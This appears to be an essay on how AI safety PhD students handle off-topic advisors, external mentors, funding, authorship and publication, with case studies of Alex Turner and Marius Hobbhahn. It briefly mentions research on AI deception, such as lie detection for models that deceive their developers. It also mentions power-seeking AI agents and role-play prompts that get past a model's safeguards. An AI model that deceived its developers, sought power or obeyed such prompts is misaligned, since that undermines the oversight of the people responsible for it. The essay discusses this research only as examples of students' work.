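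Feedback on drafts is the easiest kind to divide between the advisor and an external mentor, because the mentor can comment on a document from anywhere. The two will notice different faults. The mentor might object, for example, that tests on role-played lies don't support a claim about models that deceive their developers. The advisor will point out terms she doesn't know, which is useful because some of the thesis examiners probably won't know them either.

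Fellow students fill some of the gaps in feedback. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010) notes that people in training benefit from relationships with their peers as well as with their mentor. A safety student's labmates can help with code and method every day but can't say much about the choice of problem. Safety students at other universities can discuss the problem, and often know who else is working on it, but they see the project only when someone arranges a call.

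### What an hour a week can cover

Adam Shimi, who already had a PhD, got an hour a week from Hubinger during his LTFF grant. That is roughly 50 hours a year, about twice the minimum that Adam Gleave later recommended for most people, but only about one hour for every forty that a full-time researcher works.

Gleave, who wrote up the grant, thought the hour would provide accountability and an independent perspective. The project also suited a weekly conversation because Shimi was trying to state precisely what it means for a system to be directed at a goal, which two people can discuss without looking at any code.

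A first-year student running experiments would use up the same hour much faster. Suppose the student writes two papers a year, and the mentor reads two drafts of each at three hours a draft. That takes 12 of the 50 hours. If half of the remaining time is spent explaining what has happened since the last call, the mentor has about 19 hours a year to discuss what the student should do next. That may be enough for choosing a problem, since the choice changes slowly, but it is far too little for debugging. Students who spend their mentor's time on debugging lose help with choosing a problem, and nobody at their university can give them that help.

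The Long-Term Future Fund repeatedly funded AI Safety Camp, where participants test whether safety research suits them. Everyone at the second camp produced a write-up or some code, but Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, found no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. He thought the formats might be part of the reason, since a code repository takes a long time to read. He considered feedback on research direction one of the most important things for people new to the field. In 2021, after surveying some former participants, he still thought the camp lacked mentors, although some of them reported very substantial benefits and none reported noticing any substantial harm.

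Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the fund, described two related dangers for people who do long-term research on their own. Their work can lose touch with what a field cares about, and they get little feedback on their projects or skills. He was writing about Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher who forecast AI progress, and thought she had avoided the first danger so far. A doctoral student with an off-topic advisor and no mentor is in a similar position on safety questions, even if the supervision is good on everything else. Eth suggested showing unfinished work to more people, for example on the EA Forum. Posting there is free and reaches more readers than a student could approach one by one, but they choose what to read, and a dull intermediate result may get no reply.

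Funders could also arrange for someone to look at the work. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), another manager, Alex Zhu, wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would assess the quality of work by three independent researchers, who received $30,000 each. An assessment at the end of a grant is much less useful to the researcher than comments along the way, but it does mean that a named group of specialists sees the work, whereas FLI's one-page annual report goes to its own staff.

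### Why students copy the people around them

Feedback also influences which topic a student chooses. When Gleave explained the LTFF's grant to the anonymous Oxford student who had worked on causal inference, he said he thought it was often useful for students to begin by imitating the research direction of the people around them, because in that area they can get the most detailed and valuable comments.

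The drawback is that such a student must eventually switch to directly important work, and researchers tend to stay with their topics. Gleave was fairly confident that this student would switch. The student had interned at CHAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied long-term risks, and was considering a thesis on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve with more data and computing power. Gleave still saw a one-in-four chance that the student would not switch within three years.

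The estimate is a grantmaker's judgement about one student, made to decide on one grant, so it can't be read as a rate for students in general. This student was better connected to safety researchers than most, and one without those internships might be more likely to stay with the first topic. But this student had also chosen to apply to a fund concerned with the long-term future, and Gleave thought that people who do so while already in a PhD are very likely to continue in the field anyway.

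The grant also did not change who directed the student's work. The student already had a stipend of £15,000 a year, and the $41,869 went on things like home office equipment, a cleaning service and meals that were quicker to prepare. It renewed a grant that the fund had made when the PhD began in 2019. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would give a student in this position between two and eight extra productive hours a week, or roughly $50 to $200 an hour. The grant did not pay for more of anyone else's attention, so the reason for copying the lab was as strong as before.

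An earlier grant raised the same worry. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) describes a grant of up to $40,000 to another anonymous PhD student, whose university pay was too low to cover a new laptop. Because donors could not check the recipient's identity, the fund asked Rohin Shah, a safety researcher outside the fund, to review the grant. He mainly worried that the student might not work on safety after graduating, though he considered the risk fairly small.

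An external mentor makes a student less likely to drift towards the lab's topic by giving useful comments on a different one. The effect depends on how much time the mentor gives compared with the lab. If lab mates comment every day on work that resembles theirs and the mentor comments for an hour a week on work that doesn't, the student will make faster progress on the lab's kind of problem and may reasonably conclude that they have more talent for it. The student can reduce this difference by applying the lab's methods to a different subject, in line with Lewis Hammond's advice, and can then use the mentor's hour to discuss which problem to work on.

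### How Alex Turner found guidance

Alex Turner, his funder and a podcast host have each described parts of his doctorate at Oregon State University. He started in the autumn of 2016 and at first worked on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, which he wrote as he finished six years later, he recalls deciding he would rather face expulsion than miss a 2018 internship at CHAI. This gave him the courage to find a new advisor who would let him work on AI safety, whatever the effect on his funding. In *Swimming Upstream*, an earlier post, he wrote that he had overcome "significant institutional pressure" to make the change.

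Turner's new advisor was Prasad Tadepalli. By early 2019 Turner was in his third year and supported himself as a teaching assistant. He asked the LTFF to pay for one or more terms so that he could spend more time on alignment. It gave him $30,000, then two more grants of the same size by April 2021. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), his best-known paper from the period, lists his funders as the LTFF, CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Tadepalli's support came from the National Science Foundation.

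Despite the separate funding, Tadepalli co-authored both papers that Turner discussed on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan's podcast about reducing risks from AI. The first proposed a way to stop an AI system from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. The system is given a task and penalized whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other, randomly generated goals. In one test, the system could reach its target quickly by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route around the box. The penalty is meant to make the longer route worthwhile. When Turner wrote the paper, he couldn't explain formally why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about, and that question led to the second paper.

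Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), continued this work by examining whether people can build capable AI agents that have limited impact on the world and do not seek power, even without fully solving the alignment problem. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Tadepalli was an advisor in name only. He let Turner work on safety and co-authored the research, and Turner also got advice from many other people.

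Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-authored the first paper, and Logan Smith, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch co-authored the second. The second paper's acknowledgements also list 29 people who gave feedback, including Gleave, Hubinger, Shimi, Filan and Cody Wild, the engineer whose work at CHAI the LTFF helped to fund. The acknowledgements don't show how much each person contributed, but few doctoral students whose nearest colleagues work on other subjects could get feedback from that many people.

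Turner also got advice from strangers on LessWrong, where he reviewed the mathematics textbooks he read and asked what to study next. Habryka, who recommended all three grants, thought many others should follow this approach. On AXRP, Turner said he thought he had more of an instinct than his colleagues at Oregon State for noticing when a concept was philosophically confused or an important argument lacked detail. He described part of this as a taste he had acquired. People who lack this instinct can't easily teach it, so a safety student is likely to need to learn it from people outside the department.

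### Deferring to outside experts

Turner's account of his mistakes is mostly about those outsiders. He wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, three prominent figures in alignment, and he studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt obliged to learn as much as they knew. When a comment from someone with high status confused him, he assumed he had misread it. He worried about winning arguments and about leaving gaps in his posts that critics could attack. He stopped trying to catch up in the summer of 2021, but only began to correct his deference in the spring of his final year.

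Turner also thought he had worked on comfortable problems for too long. In the summer of 2019, Filan suggested that he work out how the parts of the whole alignment problem fit together. Turner felt unready, told himself that reading more papers would prepare him, and went back to proving theorems. He eventually decided that his method for limiting side effects was pointless for aligning very advanced AI, and that he should have moved on from both that work and the research on power-seeking much earlier.

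Habryka was among those who raised doubts about Turner's choice of problem at the time. He believed funders in his community generally gave too little feedback, so he tried to publish his real reasons for each grant. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report he wrote that work like Turner's was very unlikely to make much concrete progress on the core problems. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and he said he was endorsing how Turner worked, not his research direction. By September 2020 Turner's results had made Habryka more open to the approach, though he was still sceptical.

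Turner got a candid opinion from his funder and a good suggestion from Filan in the same year, but took about three years to act on what they implied. Perhaps this was because nobody had the job of raising the subject again. An advisor who meets a student weekly can keep asking about the diagram until it exists, while a casual remark at Berkeley is easy to put off. This is a guess about one case, and a simpler explanation is that other experts were telling him the work was good. Conflicting outside advice is hard for a student to resolve, particularly one who defers to whoever has the most status.

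Turner judged his own research harshly. A reader who had also stopped working on side effects agreed that the method had little direct use, but disagreed with him about the power-seeking research. This reader had often shown the second paper to machine learning researchers to explain why an AI system might seek power whatever its goal, and thought the results could help people build systems that don't seek power.

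Another reader thought the social mistakes were hardly mistakes. In this reader's view, new doctoral students who find a paper confusing have usually misunderstood it, but as they learn more, the confusion is more often the author's fault and they can rightly defer less. Turner's growing confidence towards the end of his degree would then be a normal part of becoming an independent researcher. The reader also worried that newcomers would take the post as advice to do the opposite from the start, and thought that wanting to impress the teacher works well for beginners.

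Both accounts can be true, since Turner's complaint was partly about how long the deference lasted. Quintin Pope thought the problem was wider than one person. Commenting on the post, he argued that status in the alignment community pushes people to imitate and impress well-known researchers, which limits what they think and are willing to say. When a prominent person makes a simple mistake, he wrote, others either assume the person is right or invent a complicated version of the error to avoid giving offence. Pope had brought Turner a new theory of alignment, and Turner noticed that he was refusing to take it seriously because optimism seemed not sceptical enough. After a few days, Turner gave the theory about a 5% chance of marking a fairly short path to a solution, and decided that this was enough to risk looking silly by promoting it.

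An engaged off-topic advisor might protect a student from some of this. A statistics professor has probably never heard of the people whose approval the student wants, and will ask for the evidence behind a famous blog post as she would for any other claim. She can't tell the student whether the famous person is right, but a student who has to explain an idea to her every week will find out fairly soon whether they believe it or are only repeating it. It is not clear from Turner's writing whether Tadepalli played this role for him.

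### What studies of mentors can show

Research on mentoring in general is mildly encouraging. *Prioritizing Mentorship as Scientific Leaders* (Deng, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that link mentorship with graduate students' productivity, confidence in their research, satisfaction and chance of finishing. The links may be modest, since earlier research quoted in *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* found that mentoring was associated with slightly better outcomes of many kinds. Promising students may also attract more mentoring, which would produce the same pattern even if mentoring had no effect.

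*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) is closer to the question of an off-topic advisor. It examines how far a successful scientist's research lies from their mentor's. The study divides each mentee's work into the mentor's primary topics, the mentor's secondary topics, and topics new to the mentee, and compares impact, measured by citations. Only 1% of mentees had more impact than their mentor in the primary topics and less in the secondary ones. Mentees who surpassed their mentors were more likely to lag behind in the primary topics and lead in the secondary ones. Their successes were concentrated in secondary and new topics, while mentees in general spread their work fairly evenly across all three.

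The study only partly supports choosing a good advisor regardless of topic. The most successful mentees did not do best on their mentor's main subject, and mentees often outperformed their mentors on moderately similar topics. That may not hold for very different topics. A student who studies how language models fail is probably at a moderate distance from a professor of language processing, but may share almost nothing with a computer graphics professor except general habits of research.

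The result is hard to rely on for other reasons too. Mentors have usually had decades to collect citations in their primary topic, so the 1% figure may reflect that head start more than the effect of supervision. Talented students may also feel more able to move away from their mentor's topic, in which case the distance results from their ability. And surpassing a mentor's citations takes most of a career, while a student with an off-topic advisor needs someone who can explain a failed experiment soon after it happens. The study's measure doesn't show whether these mentees had someone else to ask.

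*Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* summarises a 2018 study of almost 19,000 researchers, discussed mostly in connection with neuroscience, which found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to researchers' success than their graduate mentors did. Researchers benefited from combining the two mentors' ideas, and from having mentors whose expertise differed slightly from their own. Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to testing supervision by two people, and it gives some support to pairing a professor who knows the method with a researcher who knows the problem.

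In that study, however, trainees worked in one mentor's group and then the other's, and they could already do research when they joined the second. A student with an external mentor is trying to combine two people's ideas at the same time, during the years when they know least, and sees one of them for perhaps an hour a week. The finding may apply better to someone like Shimi, who finished a doctorate in one field and then took a mentor in another, than to a second-year PhD student.

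Joint papers are also an imperfect measure of how closely advisors supervise students on fellowships. In *Mentorship is not co-authorship* (Garmire, 2021), Lana Garmire, a biomedical researcher at Michigan, criticised a paper in *Nature Communications* that had treated writing papers with more senior women as a form of informal mentorship. She described a mentor as someone with more experience who is committed to passing on what they have learned, and a shared author list doesn't establish that.

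Turner's doctorate illustrates how much databases of advisors and co-authors can miss. An advisor database would link him to Tadepalli. A co-author database would add Hadfield-Menell, Smith, Shah and Critch, but it wouldn't show which of them had guided him and which had only worked with him. Neither would include Filan, who gave him the advice he most regretted ignoring. To study external mentors properly, researchers would have to ask students to name the people who commented on their work, and to say how often and on what. They would need to do this while the students were still enrolled, before success or failure had changed how they remembered it.

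## Who helps the work get published and counted towards the degree

Once a project works, conference reviewers decide whether it gets published, and the thesis committee decides whether it counts towards the degree. An advisor who co-authors the student's papers can help with both. An external mentor who co-authors them instead may know better what safety researchers want to read, but is unlikely to know what the department will accept as a thesis.

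### What publication support consists of

The student who built the lie detector first has to choose where to send the paper. NeurIPS and similar machine learning conferences reject about three in four papers. Their workshops are easier to get into but count for less, and a statistics journal may take a year to reply. An experienced author will also see that the false alarms belong in the introduction and the fourth experiment in an appendix. When the reviews arrive, the authors often have about a week to answer, sometimes by running new experiments that cost money.

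The table shows who usually does each job, and what happens when only the student and the mentor are authors.

| Kind of help | Advisor is an author | Advisor is not an author |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a venue | Advisor | Mentor, who may not know which venues the department respects |
| Shaping the paper | Advisor and lab mates | Mentor, plus the advisor if the student asks her to read it |
| Answering reviewers | All the authors, led by the student | Student, plus the mentor if he is free that week |
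| Paying for computing | Advisor's grants or university machines | Student's fellowship or the mentor's employer |
| Vouching for a newcomer | Advisor | Mentor or advisor |
| Reference letters | Advisor, who knows the paper well | Both, though the advisor may have little to say about the research |

A company mentor helps most with computing. A fellow on Anthropic's programme can spend about $15,000 a month on it, while the research fund that comes with a Buterin fellowship is $10,000 and must also cover travel. Students outside these programmes can sometimes get a grant for a single paper. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's website (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $26,000 for an anonymous applicant who needed software engineering to revise and resubmit a paper on reinforcement learning.

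Who should write a student's reference letters depends on who will read them. A university hiring a professor expects a letter from the advisor and will wonder why if there isn't one. Safety funders care more about what other safety researchers think. Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, evaluated a $167,480 grant for four people who wanted to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. None of them had an established research record, and he did not find their ideas amazing. But they had strong references from John Wentworth, a mentor at MATS, and Collin Burns, whose paper they were building on. Larsen wrote that this made him "a lot more excited". A letter from an off-topic advisor would probably have helped them less.

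### The author list

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author is usually the senior person who guided it. A student with an advisor and a mentor has two candidates for last author. The simplest rule is to choose whoever guided the research more, but some students put the advisor last because a hiring committee will look for the advisor's name there. Authors can also add a note that two people supervised the paper equally.

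It is harder to decide whether to list the advisor as an author. Under the best-known rules, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, an author must contribute substantially to the design, data or analysis, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and accept responsibility for it. Obtaining the funding or running the research group is not enough, and the advisor of a student with outside funding did not obtain that funding. A statistics professor who redesigned the test for false alarms and revised the draft is therefore an author. One who only corrected the English belongs in the acknowledgements, and a nominal advisor who only signed the forms should not appear in either place.

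Many labs are looser in practice, and some professors expect to be on every paper their students write. Students may go along with this because they need the professor's signature and a good recommendation letter. A first author loses little by adding the professor, who then has a reason to read the paper. But the professor also becomes answerable for claims about deceptive AI that she may not be able to defend, and the external mentor may resent sharing credit with someone who did nothing. A student can avoid much of this by asking the advisor at the start whether she wants to be an author and what work she would do. An off-topic advisor can then earn authorship by doing the statistics, for example.

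Advisors of the best-known safety students often co-authored their students' papers, as advisors usually do. For example, Alex Turner's two papers with his advisor, Prasad Tadepalli, were both spotlights at NeurIPS.

### Review by the mentor's employer

A mentor at a company usually needs the employer's approval before putting their name on a paper, and a dispute over that approval can affect co-authors outside the company. In late 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru and other Google researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. The researchers had written it with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the company required two weeks to review a paper and had received this one a day before the deadline. Some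 Google researchers replied that the company did not normally enforce the two weeks. The paper came out the following spring. By then Gebru had left Google. She said the company had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

Few papers cause a dispute like that, but the two weeks matter to any student, because conference deadlines are fixed and students tend to finish on the last night. A student with a company mentor should ask early how long the review takes, who can block a paper, and whether the research can come out without the mentor's name if the company refuses. This matters most when the paper criticises the company's own models. Company review can also become a problem halfway through a project if a mentor leaves a nonprofit for a company, because the new employer may want to review anything with the mentor's name on it.

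A company normally owns what its employees write at work. Students generally own the copyright in their theses, but universities often claim inventions that students make with university money or equipment. A joint paper can therefore involve three sets of rules, and its code and data may belong to a different party than its text. Access is usually a more pressing problem for the student than ownership. If the experiments ran on a company's private model, the student may be unable to repeat them when a reviewer asks for another test or an examiner doubts a result two years later.

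Anthropic's fellowship avoids much of this difficulty. According to the posting for the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, fellows mainly use open-source models and publicly available interfaces, and they aim to produce a public output such as a paper submission. A doctoral student could rerun most of that work from a university after the four-month fellowship ended. The posting does not cover who owns the code or data, so a student who wants to use them in a thesis should ask before starting.

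### Whether the paper can be a thesis chapter

Universities generally let students include joint papers in a thesis if they make clear what they did themselves. At Cambridge, students declare that the thesis is their own work and contains nothing done in collaboration except where they say so. The science faculty at Tübingen asks candidates who include joint papers to estimate what percentages of the ideas, data, analysis and writing were theirs.

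Work from a mentored programme can do badly on the first of those measures. Anthropic says its mentors "pitch" project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. A student may therefore run every experiment and write most of the paper without having come up with the question. Most examiners accept this, since many students on research assistantships also start from a professor's idea. A committee will probably still want at least one chapter that answers a question the student came up with.

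Sharing a paper with another junior researcher also takes some explaining. The posting for the 2026 cohorts gives three examples of past projects and names two fellows for each, such as Alex Cloud and Minh Le for a paper on how a model can pass on its traits through seemingly unrelated data. Two people can both be first authors, but if both are doctoral students, their committees will want to know who did what. The pair can write this down when they submit the paper, since they may disagree about it later.

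The other obstacle is that the paper may not fit the thesis. A thesis usually needs an argument that connects its chapters, and a four-month project on a company's priorities may have little to do with the other two papers. Only the advisor and committee can say whether it will count, so a student who waits until the paper is finished to ask may learn that it won't. An off-topic advisor who is not an author can read the paper much as an outside examiner will, and tell the student which parts an examiner would not follow.

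If the advisor won't accept safety work as part of the thesis, the student can still write safety papers but also has to write a thesis on something else.

### Posting a first paper on arXiv

Most machine learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before or during peer review. Until January 2026, a first-time author normally needed only a university email address to do this. Jones (2026) reports that arXiv now requires first-time posters to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, described the change as an attempt to stem a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

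An off-topic advisor can endorse a student to post a safety paper on arXiv without being able to judge its argument. Endorsers should know the student or look at the paper, and check that it suits the subject, but arXiv does not expect them to read it in detail or confirm that it is right. But endorsers must have posted enough papers of their own in the same broad area within the past five years. A computer graphics professor who posts regularly can probably endorse a student who works on language models, while a law professor who has never used arXiv can't, and neither can a safety mentor who publishes only on forums.

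arXiv's endorsement rules are stricter in one way for students who study alignment theory in a mathematics department. *Math Endorsement*, its guide for mathematicians, explains that authors may now get automatic endorsement only if they have an institutional email address and have claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. Everyone else needs an endorser, and the guide suggests that graduate students ask their thesis advisor or another active professor in their field.

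A student with an established co-author can let that person submit the first paper. The student can then claim ownership of it on arXiv and, at least in mathematics, will qualify to post the next one alone. Students who write alone, or only with co-authors as new as they are, need an advisor or mentor who will spend five minutes on arXiv's endorsement form, and should arrange this before the week of a deadline.

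Conceptual work is also harder to post on arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv's computer science section would limit review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones. Authors now need to get such papers through peer review elsewhere first. A student who writes about what it would mean to align an AI system therefore loses a convenient way to share that work, since such essays often have no experiment that would make them ordinary research papers.

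### Forum posts and conference papers

The student could post the essay on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Specialists may comment within a day, whereas conference review takes about four months, and a rejected paper has to be reviewed again elsewhere. A post can also report a result that no conference would accept, such as an idea that failed for an interesting reason. If the student is about to spend six months on the next experiment, quick comments are more useful than a publication that comes after those six months.

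Safety funders treat good posts as research. The LTFF paid $115,411 to a team of five led by Alex Turner for a post on steering vectors, a way to change a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs. Marius Hobbhahn's posts on the Alignment Forum helped him get a grant from the same fund while he was a doctoral student.

A thesis committee may give the same post no credit. Its members can't tell from the number of votes whether the work is sound, and the commenters are often strangers using nicknames. A student with twenty respected posts and no papers may be well regarded in Berkeley's AI safety community but have a warning from the department by the fourth year. The effect on jobs is similar, since staff at a safety nonprofit may have read the posts but a university hiring committee is unlikely to have read them.

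Some safety researchers think the academic form also does harm. In Bergal and colleagues' report, Oliver Habryka wrote that he deeply regretted the "overly academic/formal presentation" of Turner's theorems on why AI systems might seek power. He thought it had led people to believe the results were stronger than they were, and said Turner seemed to regret it too. Habryka had often seen the same problem in academic work that people did partly to "legitimize the field". The complaint is serious because a theorem in a conference paper can look like a proof about real AI systems when it only covers a simplified model of them. But machine learning researchers who would never open LessWrong did read Turner's paper.

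Posting first and submitting later gets most of the benefits of both. Conferences generally allow authors to share early versions, so a student can post the main result of the lie detector project, learn from the comments that another group has a better baseline, and fix this before reviewers see the paper. The drawback is that the student has to write everything twice, for readers who want different things. When the advisor is off-topic, it makes sense for the external mentor to help with the post and the advisor with the paper. Work with no chance at a conference is better left as a post, as long as the student has something else to show the committee.

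### Marius Hobbhahn in Tübingen

Hobbhahn's case is the best-documented example of safety research alongside a doctorate. He was a student at a Max Planck research school in Tübingen when the LTFF gave him $30,103 (about $3,300 a month) for nine months of independent work on AI safety. ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, written by some of the same grantmakers for a newer fund, dates the award to July 2022, and Bergal and colleagues date the decision to February. In May 2022 the LTFF also gave him $50,000 to pilot a programme encouraging promising people to move into AI safety faster.

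The fund reports that Hobbhahn published several new papers with leading researchers and then founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and studies how they work inside. Apollo soon became a partner of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The government renamed the taskforce in November 2023, so Apollo was running by then, before Hobbhahn finished his degree.

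Hobbhahn's dissertation, *Toward fast and scalable Bayesian Machine Learning* (2024), is about statistical methods for estimating how uncertain a model is, a different subject from his safety work. The first reviewer, who in Germany is usually the supervisor, was Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning at Tübingen. The fund described the safety work as running "parallel to" the PhD, which is consistent with Hobbhahn doing both kinds of research at once and earning the degree mainly for the statistical work. It is not clear how much Hennig helped with the safety work, or whether he would have accepted it as the main subject of a thesis.

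Hobbhahn also had advantages that many students lack. He already had a record of posts when he applied, and he had support from the German Scholarship Foundation, a highly selective national programme for gifted students. By giving him time, the grant may have sped up work he would have done anyway.

Someone counting the LTFF's doctoral grants from its one-line summaries would miss his, which the list describes only as "Research on AI safety".

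### The Buterin fellows' papers

The Future of Life Institute lists 15 papers as results of its doctoral fellowships, but they are connected with only five of the 15 fellows. The author lists show that the fellows' advisors were usually involved.

Stephen Casper has three papers on the list, one of them shared with two other fellows. His advisor at MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, is the last author on two. One is about finding ways to make language models misbehave. The other is the shared paper, a survey of the weaknesses of training AI systems on human feedback, which has more than 30 authors, including David Krueger, who supervised Usman Anwar at Cambridge. Hadfield-Menell is not an author of Casper's third paper, about prompts that get past a model's safeguards by having it play a character. A fellow can evidently publish without the advisor, but Casper is fifth of six authors on that paper,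 so he seems to have been helping with a project that others led.

Zhijing Jin's list is longer, with eleven papers, because it includes work by the group she now leads at Toronto. She was first author of the earliest, a 2022 study of whether language models can identify when people think it is acceptable to break a moral rule. Two of her four supervisors, Bernhard Schölkopf and Mrinmaya Sachan, were co-authors. Five of the eleven papers appeared in the main programme of a leading conference. The others went to workshops, a smaller meeting or the second-tier proceedings that one conference publishes for papers that just miss its main programme.

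Hadfield-Menell and Krueger both work on alignment, so their names on these papers are no evidence about off-topic advisors. To learn about off-topic advisors, someone would need to find the fellows whose professors work on other subjects and check the author lists of all the fellows' papers, including those no funder has listed.

### Successful cases and the rest

Funders have good reasons to publicise grants that worked. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), launched in December 2023, displays past grants to show donors what its team can do. In *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*, the team says it is proud to have supported people early in their careers, many of whom later made significant contributions. The fund's list includes Krueger's group at Cambridge, Alan Chan's visit there, and Hobbhahn, so several of the best-known examples in this subject come from one fund's selection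 of its successes.

The team made those grants at the LTFF, where 52 of the 327 grantees between January 2022 and April 2023 asked for no public report. They may have had ordinary reasons, such as not wanting an employer or supervisor to know. But a student whose safety paper was repeatedly rejected, and who then finished a thesis on another topic and took a job outside the field, is unlikely to have a page like Hobbhahn's.

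Anthropic's programme provides better evidence because the company reports what share of all participants produced or published work. When it announced the pilot, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. In the posting for the 2026 cohorts, it said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In its latest announcement, the company said that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025 and over 65% had published work from the fellowship.

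The drop may not mean that the programme got worse. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and people in the most recent cohorts have had little time to do either. But "published work" may include software or a blog post. Neither figure shows how many fellows were first authors, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close the programme came to its original aim. Roughly 70 fellows had published nothing from the programme when the company counted.

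Even 65% is high for four months of work, but Anthropic chooses its fellows from many applicants, gives them a project that a mentor has already thought about, and pays for their computing. A doctoral student with an hour a week from a mentor has none of these advantages. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of its fellows were PhD students during the fellowship, or how many of those used the paper in a thesis.
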